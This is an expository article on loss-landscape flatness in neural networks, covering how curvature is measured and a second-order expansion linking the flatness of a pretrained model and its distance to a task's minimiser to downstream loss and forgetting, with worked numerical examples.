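# Flatness of the loss landscape and transfer from pretraining to downstream tasks: the second-order account

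## What is to be explained, and what are flatness and sharpness?

A neural network computes its output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the network's prediction error, called the loss, small. The loss landscape is flat at the weights training finds if shifting them a little hardly raises the loss, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Researchers have suspected since the 1990s that networks with flatter solutions perform better on new data. More recently, they have asked whether the same is true of language models. The question takes a different form for these models because they go through several rounds of training, and their builders care mostly about performance after the last round.

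In pretraining, a model learns to predict words (or more precisely tokens, which are words or pieces of words) from the words before or around them in a very large and varied body of text. The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual word, averaged over many predictions. Developers then adapt the model to its purpose, usually by fine-tuning, which means training all the weights further on a much smaller set of examples of the task. Researchers who want to know what the pretrained network already represents often use linear probing instead. They freeze the network and train only a linear classifier on its internal representations of the inputs. They can also test the pretrained model on the task without any further training. These are all downstream evaluations, and their results can differ. A probe's result depends only on the representation,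 while the result of fine-tuning also depends on how the network behaves as its weights change.

Developers usually judge a pretrained model by a single number, its pretraining loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) observe in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that this loss generally tracks downstream performance, which is hard to measure comprehensively. But they also produced models with almost the same pretraining loss and clearly unequal accuracy on downstream tasks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, changed the optimiser (the rule that turns training signals into weight updates) for a model with 3 billion weights and improved its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 15 per cent at nearly the same pretraining loss. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained a set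 of 8-billion-weight models and found that the one with the worst pretraining loss, 0.127 above the best, scored 1.1 points ahead of all the others after fine-tuning.

So something about the weights matters besides their pretraining loss. One candidate is the shape of the loss nearby. On the second-order account, a pretrained model's excess loss on a task, relative to the task's nearest minimum, is half the squared distance to that minimum times the curvature in that direction. Most of the terms used here can be explained with just two weights.

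### A bowl with two weights

Suppose a network has just two weights, x and y, and its loss is L = 2x² + 0.05y². If we draw the loss as a height above the (x, y) plane, we get a loss landscape, here a long, narrow bowl with its bottom at the origin. The gradient is the list of slopes along x and y, which is (4x, 0.1y). It points in the direction of steepest climb, and training takes small steps the other way. At the origin both slopes are zero and no small change of the weights lowers the loss, so the origin is a minimiser.

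The gradient is zero at every minimiser of a smooth loss, so we cannot use it to tell a steep bowl from a shallow one. For that we need second derivatives, the rates at which the slopes change. In this bowl they are 4 in the x direction and 0.1 in the y direction. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of all second derivatives, so here it has 4 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving from the minimiser by a displacement Δ raises the loss by ½ΔᵀHΔ, which is 2 for one unit along x and 0.05 for one unit along y.

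In a real network the weights interact, so the steep and shallow directions each combine many weights. Every Hessian still has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, that do not interact with one another, and the curvature along each is an eigenvalue. "Sharpness" is a summary of these eigenvalues, and researchers use different summaries.

The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its eigenvalues, 4.1 for the bowl. Dividing it by the number of weights gives 2.05, the average curvature over all directions. Liu and colleagues measure flatness by the trace. The top eigenvalue, 4, is the highest curvature in any direction. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) use "sharpness" only for this eigenvalue, though they note that other definitions exist.

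Directional sharpness is the curvature along a chosen direction u, given by uᵀHu/‖u‖². Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, call this directional curvature. In the bowl it is 4 along x, 0.1 along y and 2.05 along the diagonal between them. It cannot exceed the top eigenvalue but can fall far below it. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, define the quantity differently, dividing by the product of the update direction and the gradient instead of by ‖u‖². The two definitions agree for plain gradient descent but differ for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which language-model developers generally use.

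The trace and the top eigenvalue can vary even more independently in high dimensions than in two. If a model has a million weights, with curvature 4 in one direction and 0.1 in every other, the trace is about 100,004 and the top eigenvalue is 4. Halving the curvature in the steep direction halves the top eigenvalue but barely changes the trace. Doubling the curvature in all the other directions nearly doubles the trace and leaves the top eigenvalue at 4. A claim that one model is "flatter" than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

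### Measuring curvature without writing down the Hessian

The Hessian H of a network with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody writes it down, but one can compute its product with a chosen vector v. If g is the gradient, then gᵀv is a single number, and its derivative with respect to the weights is Hv. According to *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), this takes the same amount of computation as one backpropagation, the pass that computes a gradient in ordinary training.

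One Hessian-vector product is enough to compute the directional sharpness along v. Power iteration finds the top eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Hessian and rescaling it to unit length each time. In the bowl, each multiplication stretches the x part fourfold and shrinks the y part to a tenth, so the vector soon points along x.

Hutchinson's estimator approximates the trace by averaging vᵀHv over many random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1. In vᵀHv, each diagonal entry of the Hessian is multiplied by vᵢ², which is always 1. Each off-diagonal entry is multiplied by vᵢvⱼ, which is −1 as often as +1 and so averages to zero. The average therefore approaches the sum of the diagonal, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. For example, if the bowl is turned by 45 degrees, its Hessian has 2.05 on the diagonal and 1.95 off it. The draw (1, 1) gives 8.0 and the draw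 (1, −1) gives 0.2. Each is far from the trace, but their average equals it, at 4.1.

These methods also work on language models, though with some difficulty. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) used power iteration for the top eigenvalue and reported the trace per weight, with the same batches of text for every model to keep the comparison fair. The measurements required a plain implementation of attention, the operation that combines information across words, because the fast implementations do not support differentiating twice. Kalra and colleagues describe the same obstacle and add that the iterative methods can need hundreds of rounds and sometimes fail to converge. They report that most studies of sharpness have used models with around 10 million weights.

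Kalra and colleagues propose a substitute, critical sharpness, defined as 2/η, where η is the smallest step size at which a step in the optimiser's next direction raises the loss. In the bowl, the gradient at (1, 0) is (4, 0), so a step of size ½ lands at (−1, 0), where the loss is the same. Any larger step raises the loss, so critical sharpness is 2 divided by ½, or 4, which equals the curvature in that direction. Finding η takes only five or six evaluations of the loss, which let Kalra and colleagues track critical sharpness in models of up to 7 billion weights. It measures curvature along only one direction, so it matches the top eigenvalue only when the gradient points along the top eigenvector.

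Liu and colleagues found another way to avoid computing second derivatives. When a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, the trace of the Hessian equals the average squared length of the gradient of the log-probability, with words drawn from the model's own predictions. They estimated this average by drawing 50 words for each of 10,000 masked sentences. The method requires a model whose loss is close to the lowest attainable, which was possible on their artificial datasets but is not yet possible on real text at scale.

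The simplest test is to add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and record how much the loss rises. For small σ, the contribution of the gradient averages out, and the mean rise is ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) estimates a "finite-scale" trace by dividing the average rise by σ², with noise scaled to the size of the weights. Another test, which requires no labels, is to compare the predicted probabilities before and after adding the noise. Their average Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, leads to the same trace if the predictions match the true probabilities.

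This equivalence fails for larger noise, because the weights leave the region where the loss is close to quadratic. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) compares the loss under noise with its second-order approximation, and concludes that curvature is not enough to explain the damage when the noise is strong. A noise test at a realistic scale measures something different from the trace, and may well be more useful, since fine-tuning does not move weights by infinitesimal amounts.

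### Where the idea came from

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* and at greater length in *Flat Minima* (1997), defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. They sought flat minima because of the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that takes the fewest bits to write down. Weights at a flat minimum can be specified with fewer digits than weights at a sharp one. To calculate the number of bits, they drew a box around the solution, whose half-width Δwᵢ is the amount by which weight i can vary, along with all the others, before the training error exceeds a tolerable level. The description length in bits is the sum of −log Δwᵢ. In the bowl above, x has to be about six times as precise as y, which takes 2.7 extra bits. Their algorithm minimised the training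 error plus this description length. On a noisy classification problem with 200 training points, where no method can get below 9.27 per cent errors, ten ordinary networks exceeded that minimum by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, and ten networks trained with the new algorithm exceeded it by at most 0.25.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used flatness to explain why networks perform worse on new data when each training step averages over a large batch of examples. They trained six classifiers with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training data. The large-batch versions generally fitted the training data about as well, but their test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower. Their sharpness, measured as the largest relative rise in loss within a small box around the solution, was one to two orders of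 magnitude higher. The loss rose steeply in only about 5 per cent of the dimensions of weight space. Keskar and colleagues proposed that small batches give noisy gradients, and that the noise pushes the weights out of narrow basins. Later work questioned whether batch size itself was responsible. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) traced the gap to the smaller number of updates in large-batch training, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes image classifiers that lost no accuracy with batches of up to 8,192. Keskar and colleagues had found a strong correlation between sharpness and test accuracy, but the amount of training could have affected both.

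### Three things called generalisation

Both lines of work concern generalisation from training data to test data of the same task. Kalra and colleagues note that flatter solutions generalise better in some settings and worse in others. This kind of generalisation is also a minor concern for language models. The pretraining corpus is so large that, as Liu and colleagues stress, the loss on the training text is typically close to the loss on fresh text of the same kind, which leaves little gap for flatness to reduce.

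Transfer is the step from pretraining data to a new task. The opening puzzle is about transfer: two models can predict fresh text equally well and still differ on a new task. An argument about overfitting does not explain this difference. If flatness helps, it must be because, among weight settings that predict text equally well, the flatter ones are better starting points for other tasks. Liu and colleagues call a training method's tendency to end in one such setting rather than another its implicit bias.

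Watts and colleagues study a different property, robustness to later changes in the weights. The weights change during fine-tuning on a narrow task, and also during quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. The researchers ask how much of the original ability survives, and they use Gaussian noise to stand in for changes that can't be foreseen during pretraining. The old picture of the box applies almost literally here, since removing digits should do little harm to a model whose weights need few of them. But robustness doesn't prove transfer, because a model could keep its old abilities very well and still be slow to acquire a new one.

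The phrase "generalisation gap" is also confusing because papers use it differently. Keskar and colleagues use it for the shortfall in test performance of networks trained with large batches. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) uses it for the difference in performance between a pretrained network and a freshly initialised one after both have trained on the same task. In that paper's image experiments, the pretrained network did worse.

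Which curvature one should measure also depends on whether one is studying transfer or robustness. For robustness, it is the curvature of the pretraining loss around the pretrained weights. Transfer depends on the downstream loss, which has different minimisers.

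## How does a second-order expansion split the downstream loss?

Let P(w) be the pretraining loss and D(w) the downstream loss of a network with weights w, and let w₀ be the weights at the end of pretraining. Chen and colleagues explain D(w₀), the model's loss on the downstream task before any fine-tuning, by comparing w₀ with a nearby setting of the weights that suits the task better.

### Expanding around the task's minimiser

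A large network has many minimisers for any one task. Chen and colleagues define w* as the one closest to w₀ in straight-line distance, so D(w*) is the floor loss. Nobody can search all of a language model's minimisers for the closest one, so in their experiments Chen and colleagues train from w₀ on the task's data with small steps and use the endpoint as w*. This endpoint is presumably close to w₀, but it may not be the closest minimiser.

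Now move in a straight line from w* to w₀. Let d be the distance between them, u the direction, and f(r) the downstream loss after covering a distance r. At the start, f equals the floor loss and its slope is zero, because w* is a minimiser. At the end, f equals D(w₀). In between, the second derivative of f is the directional sharpness uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian of the downstream loss at the point reached. Since the slope starts at zero, only curvature can build it up, and the slope in turn raises the loss. Integrating twice gives

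D(w₀) = D(w*) + ∫₀ᵈ (d − r) f″(r) dr.

Curvature close to w* counts for more than curvature close to w₀, because any slope it adds acts over the whole remaining distance, d − r. If the curvature is the same all along the line, the integral is ½d² times that curvature. If it varies, the integral is ½d² times a weighted average of it. A continuously varying curvature must equal its own average somewhere, so there is at least one point ξ on the line for which

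D(w₀) = D(w*) + ½d² · uᵀH(ξ)u.

The downstream loss is therefore the floor loss plus the quadratic term, which is called the Lagrange remainder. Although this is called a second-order expansion, it is exact, even if w₀ is far from w* and the landscape between them isn't bowl-shaped. The average curvature can even be negative if w₀ lies beyond a ridge, on the slope down to a deeper and more distant minimiser. The theorem guarantees that ξ exists but gives no way to find it.

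Suppose the two-weight bowl from the previous section is a task's loss, with curvature 4 along x and 0.1 along y, and pretraining ends at a distance of 0.5 from the minimiser. The curvature in a given direction is constant here, so the position of ξ does not matter. If w₀ lies along x, the quadratic term is ½ × 0.5² × 4 = 0.5. If it lies along y, the term is ½ × 0.5² × 0.1 = 0.0125, which is forty times smaller, even though the bowl has the same trace of 4.1 and top eigenvalue of 4 in both cases. A model would have to be about 3.2 from the minimiser along y to lose as much as a model 0.5 away along x.

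At this distance, the quadratic term is 0.5 for a model that lies in the worst direction, where the curvature equals the top eigenvalue, and about 0.26 for a model in a typical direction, where the curvature is average. Models in directions with other curvatures have different quadratic terms.

### The cost of not knowing the point

Calculating a value from the formula requires measuring the curvature at a particular point, and the obvious choice is w*. The error this introduces depends on how quickly the Hessian changes. If it changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, the curvature at distance r differs from the curvature at w* by at most ρr, and putting ρr into the integral above gives a maximum error of ρd³/6. *Cubic regularized subspace Newton for non-convex optimization* (2024) states this bound for functions in general. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022)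 describes an optimiser, due to Nesterov and Polyak, that adds the same cubic term to a quadratic model of the loss so that it does not rely on the model too far from the current weights.

For example, suppose the loss exceeds its minimum by 2r² + r³ at a distance r from w* along the line. The curvature is then 4 at w* and grows by 6 per unit of distance. If the pretrained weights w₀ are at a distance of 0.5, the true rise is 0.625. Using the curvature at w* gives 0.5, which is too low by 0.125, exactly the bound for ρ = 6. The curvature at w₀ is easier to measure because it doesn't require finding w*, but it is 7 and gives 0.875, which is too high by 0.25. A curvature of 5 would give the true rise, and the curvature has that value a third of the way from w* to w₀.

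The same error makes the quadratic term a much less reliable estimate of the loss increase in flat directions than in steep ones. With ρ = 6 and d = 0.5, an error of 0.125 is a quarter of the quadratic term in the steep direction of the bowl and ten times that term in the shallow direction. This is the worst case, and the error may be smaller in real landscapes. Still, very low curvature at the minimiser does not by itself guarantee a low loss at some distance from it.

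A quadratic is also symmetric, but real valleys may not be. In the example, the loss rises by only 0.375 on the other side of the minimiser, at r = −0.5, while the quadratic formula with curvature 4 gives 0.5 on both sides. *Asymmetric Valleys* (He, Huang and Yuan, 2019) looked for such lopsided directions in three image classifiers, each trained five times on each of two datasets, and found them at every solution. In one case, at distances between 1.2 and 2.5 from the solution, the slope stayed below 0.2 on one side and exceeded 1.5 on the other. The paper traced much of this asymmetry to batch normalisation, which language models generally do not use, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to them.

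### The shifted copy, and the floor it leaves out

Earlier work on test accuracy used a similar argument. Keskar and colleagues illustrated it with a sketch of two curves of nearly the same shape, one for the training loss and one for the test loss, shifted slightly sideways from each other. Training finds the bottom of the training curve, where the test loss is low if the minimum is wide but high if it is narrow.

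*ZENITH* (2026) states the sketch mathematically. If the test loss at any weights w equals the training loss at w + c, for a fixed shift c, then the test loss at the training minimiser exceeds the training loss there by at most ½‖c‖² times the top eigenvalue. This is a special case of the expansion around the task's minimiser, with the test data as the downstream task and the size of the shift as the distance d. Because the two losses differ only by the shift, they have the same minimum value and the same curvature at their minima, so the test loss is exactly as flat as the training loss.

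He et al. tested how closely the test loss matches a shifted copy of the training loss. They plotted both losses along one direction through the weights of a 110-layer image classifier. The largest gap between the curves was 0.223, and shifting the test curve sideways by 0.4 reduced it to 0.0335. They report similar results for other directions, networks and datasets, so the shapes match well, at least for data of the same kind. They also prove that when the valley is lopsided and the test loss is randomly shifted, weights slightly towards the gentler side have a lower expected test loss than the exact training minimiser. A purely quadratic account could not give this result, because in a symmetric bowl with random shifts, the minimum has the lowest expected test loss.

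Before comparing the curves, however, He and colleagues removed the vertical difference between them by shifting the test loss until its minimum equalled that of the training loss. This is harmless for their purpose, because they compare points in the same valley, where a constant added to the loss at every point cancels out. The shift does cause a problem when comparing pretrained models on a new task.

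*Exploring Flat Minima for Domain Generalization with Large Learning Rates* (2023) extends the picture from fresh data of the same kind to an unseen domain, which is closer to transfer. It argues that a change in the inputs is equivalent, up to a constant, to a perturbation of the weights, and shows a case with artistic images in which the shifted training loss is close to the actual test loss. But the network still recognises the same categories in the new domain. Moving from web text to mathematics problems changes more than the inputs, and it is hard to see why the loss on the problems should be a shifted copy of the loss on the web text.

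The gap between the downstream loss and the pretraining loss is

D(w₀) − P(w₀) = [D(w*) − P(w₀)] + ½d² · uᵀH(ξ)u.

If pretraining has reached a minimiser, P(w₀) is the floor of the pretraining loss, and the term in brackets is the difference between two floors. This difference can be large, and it can be negative. The 3-billion-weight model that Chen and colleagues trained with a standard optimiser had a pretraining loss of 1.606. Its loss was 2.265 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 1.259 on GSM8K, 1.116 on the programming test HumanEval and 1.054 on the mathematics test MATH. Unless the average curvature is negative, the quadratic term can only add to the floor, so the floor for MATH must be at least 0.55 below the pretraining loss. The likely reason is unrelated to flatness: worked solutions to mathematics problems are more predictable, word by word, than typical pretraining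 text.

Two models can have different floors on the same task, because w* is the minimiser closest to each model's own weights and so usually differs between them. The floors therefore may not cancel when we compare the models, as they would if they depended only on how predictable the task is. Suppose model A has a floor of 1.00 and a quadratic term of 0.20, and model B has a floor of 1.15 and a quadratic term of 0.10. B's loss on the task is 0.05 higher, even though B may well be flatter or closer to its minimiser. This can happen even when the two models have equal pretraining losses. Chen and colleagues expect that when pretraining brings the weights closer to the tasks' minimisers, it usually also raises the floor or makes the landscape sharper, since otherwise it would also make training much faster than anyone has managed.

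The floor matters even more once fine-tuning begins. The expansion describes the model at the end of pretraining. If fine-tuning then moves the weights all the way to w*, the quadratic term becomes zero and only the floor remains. Fine-tuning can correct displacements fastest along steep directions. In the bowl, gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 removes a displacement along x in one step, but needs about 27 steps to halve a displacement along y. So a sharp direction that adds a lot to the loss before fine-tuning may add nothing afterwards. Any claim that flatness improves results after fine-tuning needs a further argument, for instance that fine-tuning stops early or that its examples do not represent the task well.

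### Forgetting needs a different expansion

Fine-tuning moves the weights from w₀ to new weights w₁, and the model may become worse at predicting general text. This forgetting is P(w₁) − P(w₀), in which the downstream loss does not appear at all. Watts and colleagues approximate it by expanding the pretraining loss around the pretrained weights. With δ = w₁ − w₀,

P(w₁) ≈ P(w₀) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ,

where g and H are now the gradient and Hessian of the pretraining loss at w₀. They drop the gradient term, on the ground that long pretraining makes the gradient small. Forgetting is then half the squared distance that fine-tuning moves the weights, times the directional sharpness of the pretraining loss along that move.

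Dropping the gradient term needs more justification here than it did before. The gradient is zero at w* because w* is a minimiser by definition, but developers usually stop pretraining when their budget runs out, not when the gradient reaches zero. The gradient's contribution grows with the distance moved and the curvature's with the square of that distance, so a nonzero gradient always matters more for short enough moves. If the slope along δ is 0.01 and the curvature is 0.1, the two contributions are equal at a distance of 0.2. With the same slope and a curvature of 4, they are equal at 0.005. Neglecting the gradient is therefore safest in directions of high curvature. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that it is usually safe. In experiments that trained networks on one task and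 then another, the gradient term accounted for little of the measured forgetting and sometimes had the wrong sign.

The expansions for transfer and forgetting look alike, but the first uses the curvature of the task loss and the second uses the curvature of the pretraining loss. Suppose fine-tuning goes exactly to the nearest minimiser, so that w₁ = w*. Both expansions then follow the same straight line between w₀ and w*, in opposite directions. Let the pretraining loss be the familiar bowl, with curvature 4 along x and 0.1 along y, and let the model start at its bottom. Let the task loss have its minimiser 0.5 away along x and the curvatures swapped, 0.1 along x and 4 along y. Before fine-tuning, the model's excess loss on the task is only 0.0125. Fine-tuning removes this excess but raises the pretraining loss by 0.5.

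Halving the curvature of the pretraining loss along x would halve the forgetting in this example but would not change the excess loss on the task. Evidence about forgetting is therefore evidence about transfer only under the further assumption that the two losses have similar curvature in the relevant direction.

*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) gives an early version of the expansion for forgetting. It notes that if the move spreads evenly over all the eigenvectors of the Hessian, forgetting should follow the trace more closely than the top eigenvalue. Peng and colleagues give reason to doubt that the move spreads evenly. They write forgetting as half the product of three factors: the squared length of the move, the average curvature over all directions, and an alignment factor, which is the curvature along the move divided by the average curvature.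 The alignment factor is about 1 for a random move, but it was on the order of a thousand in their experiments. Nearly 10 per cent of the move's squared length lay in the 0.06 per cent of directions with the highest curvature.

This happened even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similarity between the tasks cannot be the whole explanation. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the old training, which leaves weight matrices dominated by a few directions. Those matrices shape both the curvature of the old loss and the gradients of the new one, concentrating both in the same small subspace. Their networks were much smaller than today's language models, and their mathematical analysis covers only linear networks. But if a factor anywhere near a thousand holds more generally, the trace alone is a poor guide to forgetting, because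 two models with the same trace, moved the same distance, could forget very different amounts.

One can also expand the downstream loss around the pretrained weights w₀. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) does this for the loss on a second task, expanding it around the weights that training on a first task produced. The gradient there does not vanish, and fine-tuning follows it. If h is the gradient of the downstream loss at w₀ and H its Hessian there, a gradient step of size η changes the downstream loss by about −η‖h‖² + ½η²hᵀHh. This describes how quickly the model starts to learn the task. One can compute it before fine-tuning, whereas one can do an analysis based on the distance between two minimisers only after training on the second task. But the expansion does not show where learning will end, so it gives neither the floor nor the distance to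 it.

### Do flatness and closeness hold "all second-order information"?

Chen and colleagues conclude that flatness and closeness together contain "all second-order information" about how well a pretrained model does downstream. This fairly describes their equation, because once the floor is set aside and the gradient has vanished, the only term left is a squared distance times a curvature. In a sense the claim is too modest, because measuring the curvature at ξ also accounts for the effects of every higher order.

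But "flatness" here means only the curvature of the downstream loss along one line, at a point nobody can identify. The bowl shows that the trace and top eigenvalue at w* or w₀ do not give this curvature. Flatness and distance also describe only the loss above the floor, so a model could be flatter and closer than another and still have a higher downstream loss if its floor is higher.

There is a deeper problem with reading the equation as an explanation. Rearranged, it reads

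uᵀH(ξ)u = 2[D(w₀) − D(w*)] / d².

Some value of the average curvature makes this split true for any two losses and any distance, so no experiment could contradict it. "Flatter is better" only becomes a prediction with an added assumption about the other quantities, usually that the floor and the distance stay the same while the curvature changes.

Whether the flatter model does better downstream depends on which quantity is held equal. If two models have equal floors on a task and are equally far from their minimisers, the excess loss is proportional to the curvature, so the flatter model has the lower loss. If their downstream gradients at w₀ are equal in size instead, the flatter model must be further from its minimiser, because the gradient of a quadratic loss is the curvature times the distance. With a gradient of 0.2 and a curvature of 4, the distance is 0.05 and the excess loss is 0.005.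 With the same gradient and a curvature of 0.1, the distance is 2 and the excess loss is 0.2, which is forty times as large. The bound on distance that Chen and colleagues derive from gradients also has curvature in its denominator.

The division into two factors also depends on how one measures the weights. Halving the unit for the weights doubles every distance and cuts every curvature to a quarter, but leaves the quadratic term unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) argues more generally that the geometry of the weight space can change which of two networks counts as flatter. So the distance and the curvature have to be in the same units for both models before anyone can say which of them accounts for a difference in loss.

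Chen and colleagues deal with this in the simplest version of their theory by giving every task the same curvature, so that only the distances and the floors can vary. A test of flatness would instead need models that have the same floor and lie equally far from their minimisers but differ in curvature along the way. This is hard because the experimenter has to find w* for each model before knowing whether the comparison is fair.

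## Which flatness counts: of which loss, in which direction and in which units?

The expansion for transfer contains the curvature of the downstream loss along the line from the task's minimiser w* to the pretrained weights w₀. Studies of language models more often measure the trace or top eigenvalue of the pretraining loss's Hessian at w₀, which requires neither the task's data nor its minimiser. These measures are better substitutes the more similar the two losses are and the more typical the line's direction is. A more awkward problem is that measured curvature can differ enormously between sets of weights that compute exactly the same function.

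### The task's share of the pretraining mix

Suppose text of the task's kind makes up a share α of the pretraining mix. The pretraining loss is then P = αD + (1 − α)R, where R is the average loss on everything else. Second derivatives combine in the same proportions, so at any point and along any direction u,

uᵀH_P u = α · uᵀH_D u + (1 − α) · uᵀH_R u.

If the loss on the rest of the mix has no negative curvature there, the last term is at least zero, and dropping it gives

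uᵀH_D u ≤ uᵀH_P u / α.

A flat pretraining loss therefore puts a ceiling on the task's curvature. If the task makes up half the mix, the ceiling is twice the pretraining curvature. If it makes up 1 per cent, the ceiling is a hundred times the pretraining curvature, which is too high to be much use in comparing models. Suppose two models have pretraining curvatures of 0.1 and 0.4, so that the ceilings are 10 and 40. The task's curvature could still be 8 for the first model and 2 for the second, with the rest of the mix accounting for the remaining pretraining curvature, so the model with the flatter pretraining loss would be four times as sharp on the task.

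The condition on the rest of the mix also matters more when the share is small. When the share is 1 per cent, a curvature of −0.01 in the rest raises the ceiling by 0.99. If w₀ is a minimiser of the pretraining loss, the total curvature there can't be negative, but one part can have negative curvature if the others offset it. There is no ceiling for a task that has no counterpart in the mix.

Chen and colleagues multiply each source's loss by its share before averaging, and their simplest theorem gives all these weighted losses the same curvature. For that to hold, the per-example loss of a source with a 1 per cent share would have to be fifty times as sharp as that of a source with a 50 per cent share.

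Even with one kind of data, sharpness depends on which examples define the loss. The experiments in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) suggest that the minima that networks reach with large datasets would probably look sharp on smaller ones. In the paper's high-dimensional problems, no flat minimum performed as well as these sharp ones. Since a task's dataset is usually much smaller than a pretraining corpus, sharpness on the task's examples may not be a bad sign.

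### What the top eigenvalue and the trace leave open

Flatness also depends on the direction in which it is measured. No direction has more curvature than the top eigenvalue, so Chen and colleagues bound the directional sharpness in their expansion by the Hessian's spectral norm, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. They then bound the spectral norm by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. In the earlier example of a million weights, with curvature 4 in one direction and 0.1 in all the others, the Frobenius norm is about 100, while the curvature along a random line is about 0.1.

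The trace is an upper bound only where no curvature is negative, because negative eigenvalues cancel positive ones. A Hessian with eigenvalues 4 and −3.9 has a trace of 0.1 but a curvature of 4 in one direction. The downstream loss has no negative curvature at w*, but the expansion uses the curvature at ξ, a point between w* and w₀, where it may be negative.

The bounds establish little when combined. Suppose the pretraining loss has a top eigenvalue of 4 all along the line, the task makes up 1 per cent of the mix, and w₀ is 0.5 from w*. The task's curvature is then at most 4 / 0.01 = 400, so the quadratic term is at most ½ × 0.5² × 400 = 50. A model that guesses uniformly among 100,000 tokens has a loss of only 11.5. If the line had average curvature, here 0.1, and the task curved like the rest of the mix, the quadratic term would be ½ × 0.5² × 0.1 = 0.0125.

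The trace or top eigenvalue of the pretraining loss may still correlate with the relevant curvature across models, but this has to be tested. The trace divided by the number of weights should be the better guide if the line points in a typical direction. The top eigenvalue may be better if the line lies mostly in the steepest directions, as Peng and colleagues found for the move between two tasks.

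### The same function at different weights

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* raised the objection about units. Consider a network with one hidden unit, which multiplies its input by w₁, replaces a negative result with zero (the ReLU activation) and multiplies by w₂. If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the loss for positive w₁ is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

At a minimiser, where w₁w₂ = 1, the second derivatives are w₂² in the w₁ direction and w₁² in the w₂ direction, so the trace is w₁² + w₂². It is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). One eigenvalue is zero in both cases, so the top eigenvalue equals the trace and differs by the same factor. Yet the two networks give identical outputs for every input, returning positive inputs unchanged and turning negative inputs into zero.

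The same trick works in larger ReLU networks: multiply one layer by any positive number and divide the next by it. The paper proves that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum with an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue and trace. In deep networks, many eigenvalues can become large at once. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one can rescale each hidden unit separately, so a layer with a thousand units has a thousand arbitrary scales.

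Older definitions of flatness have the same trouble. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define a flat minimum as a large connected region of nearly constant error. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this region has infinite volume at every minimum because it extends along an endless valley of equivalent weights, so all minima count as equally flat. Measuring flatness by the worst loss within a fixed radius gives different values for equivalent minima. Within 0.1 of (1, 1) the loss reaches only about 0.011, but within 0.1 of the equivalent point (0.1, 10) it reaches 0.5, because that radius is large enough to set w₁ to zero, which makes the network's output zero.

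Language models don't generally use plain ReLU layers, but da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, describe similar symmetries in almost any modern network. For example, multiplying the weights that feed directly into a normalisation layer by ten leaves the output unchanged, because the layer restores a standard scale, but it divides the curvature in those weights by a hundred. So if two training runs end with weights of different sizes there, one may measure as flatter only because of that difference.

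These are all linear changes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* shows that where the gradient isn't zero, a nonlinear change of coordinates also gives the Hessian an extra term proportional to the gradient. The downstream loss usually has a nonzero gradient at w₀, so even the sign of its curvature there can depend on the coordinates.

### What rescaling does to the expansion

Any linear rescaling, including a change of unit, leaves the quadratic term unchanged as long as we apply it to both endpoints. If every weight vector w becomes Aw, the displacement Δ becomes AΔ and the Hessian H becomes A⁻ᵀHA⁻¹, so the factors of A cancel in ΔᵀHΔ. Straight lines stay straight, so ξ moves to Aξ and the formula remains exact.

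Rescaling does change the split into distance and curvature, and it can change which minimiser is nearest. Suppose pretraining the one-unit network ends at (1.1, 1.1), whose nearest minimiser is (1, 1), and we then multiply w₁ by ten and divide w₂ by ten. The first two rows below show this pair of points before and after the rescaling. The third row uses the rescaled pretrained weights and the minimiser nearest to them.

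| Pretrained weights | Task's minimiser | Distance | Average curvature | Quadratic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | (1, 1) | 0.141 | 2.2 | 0.022 |
| (11, 0.11) | (10, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| (11, 0.11) | (11, 0.091) | 0.019 | 121 | 0.022 |

The model computes the same function and has the same loss in every row. In the second row it looks flat but far from its minimiser, and in the third it looks extremely sharp but very close to it. The floor loss here is zero for all the minimisers. In a real network, the newly chosen minimiser could have a different floor loss, and then the quadratic term would change too, because only the sum of the two is fixed.

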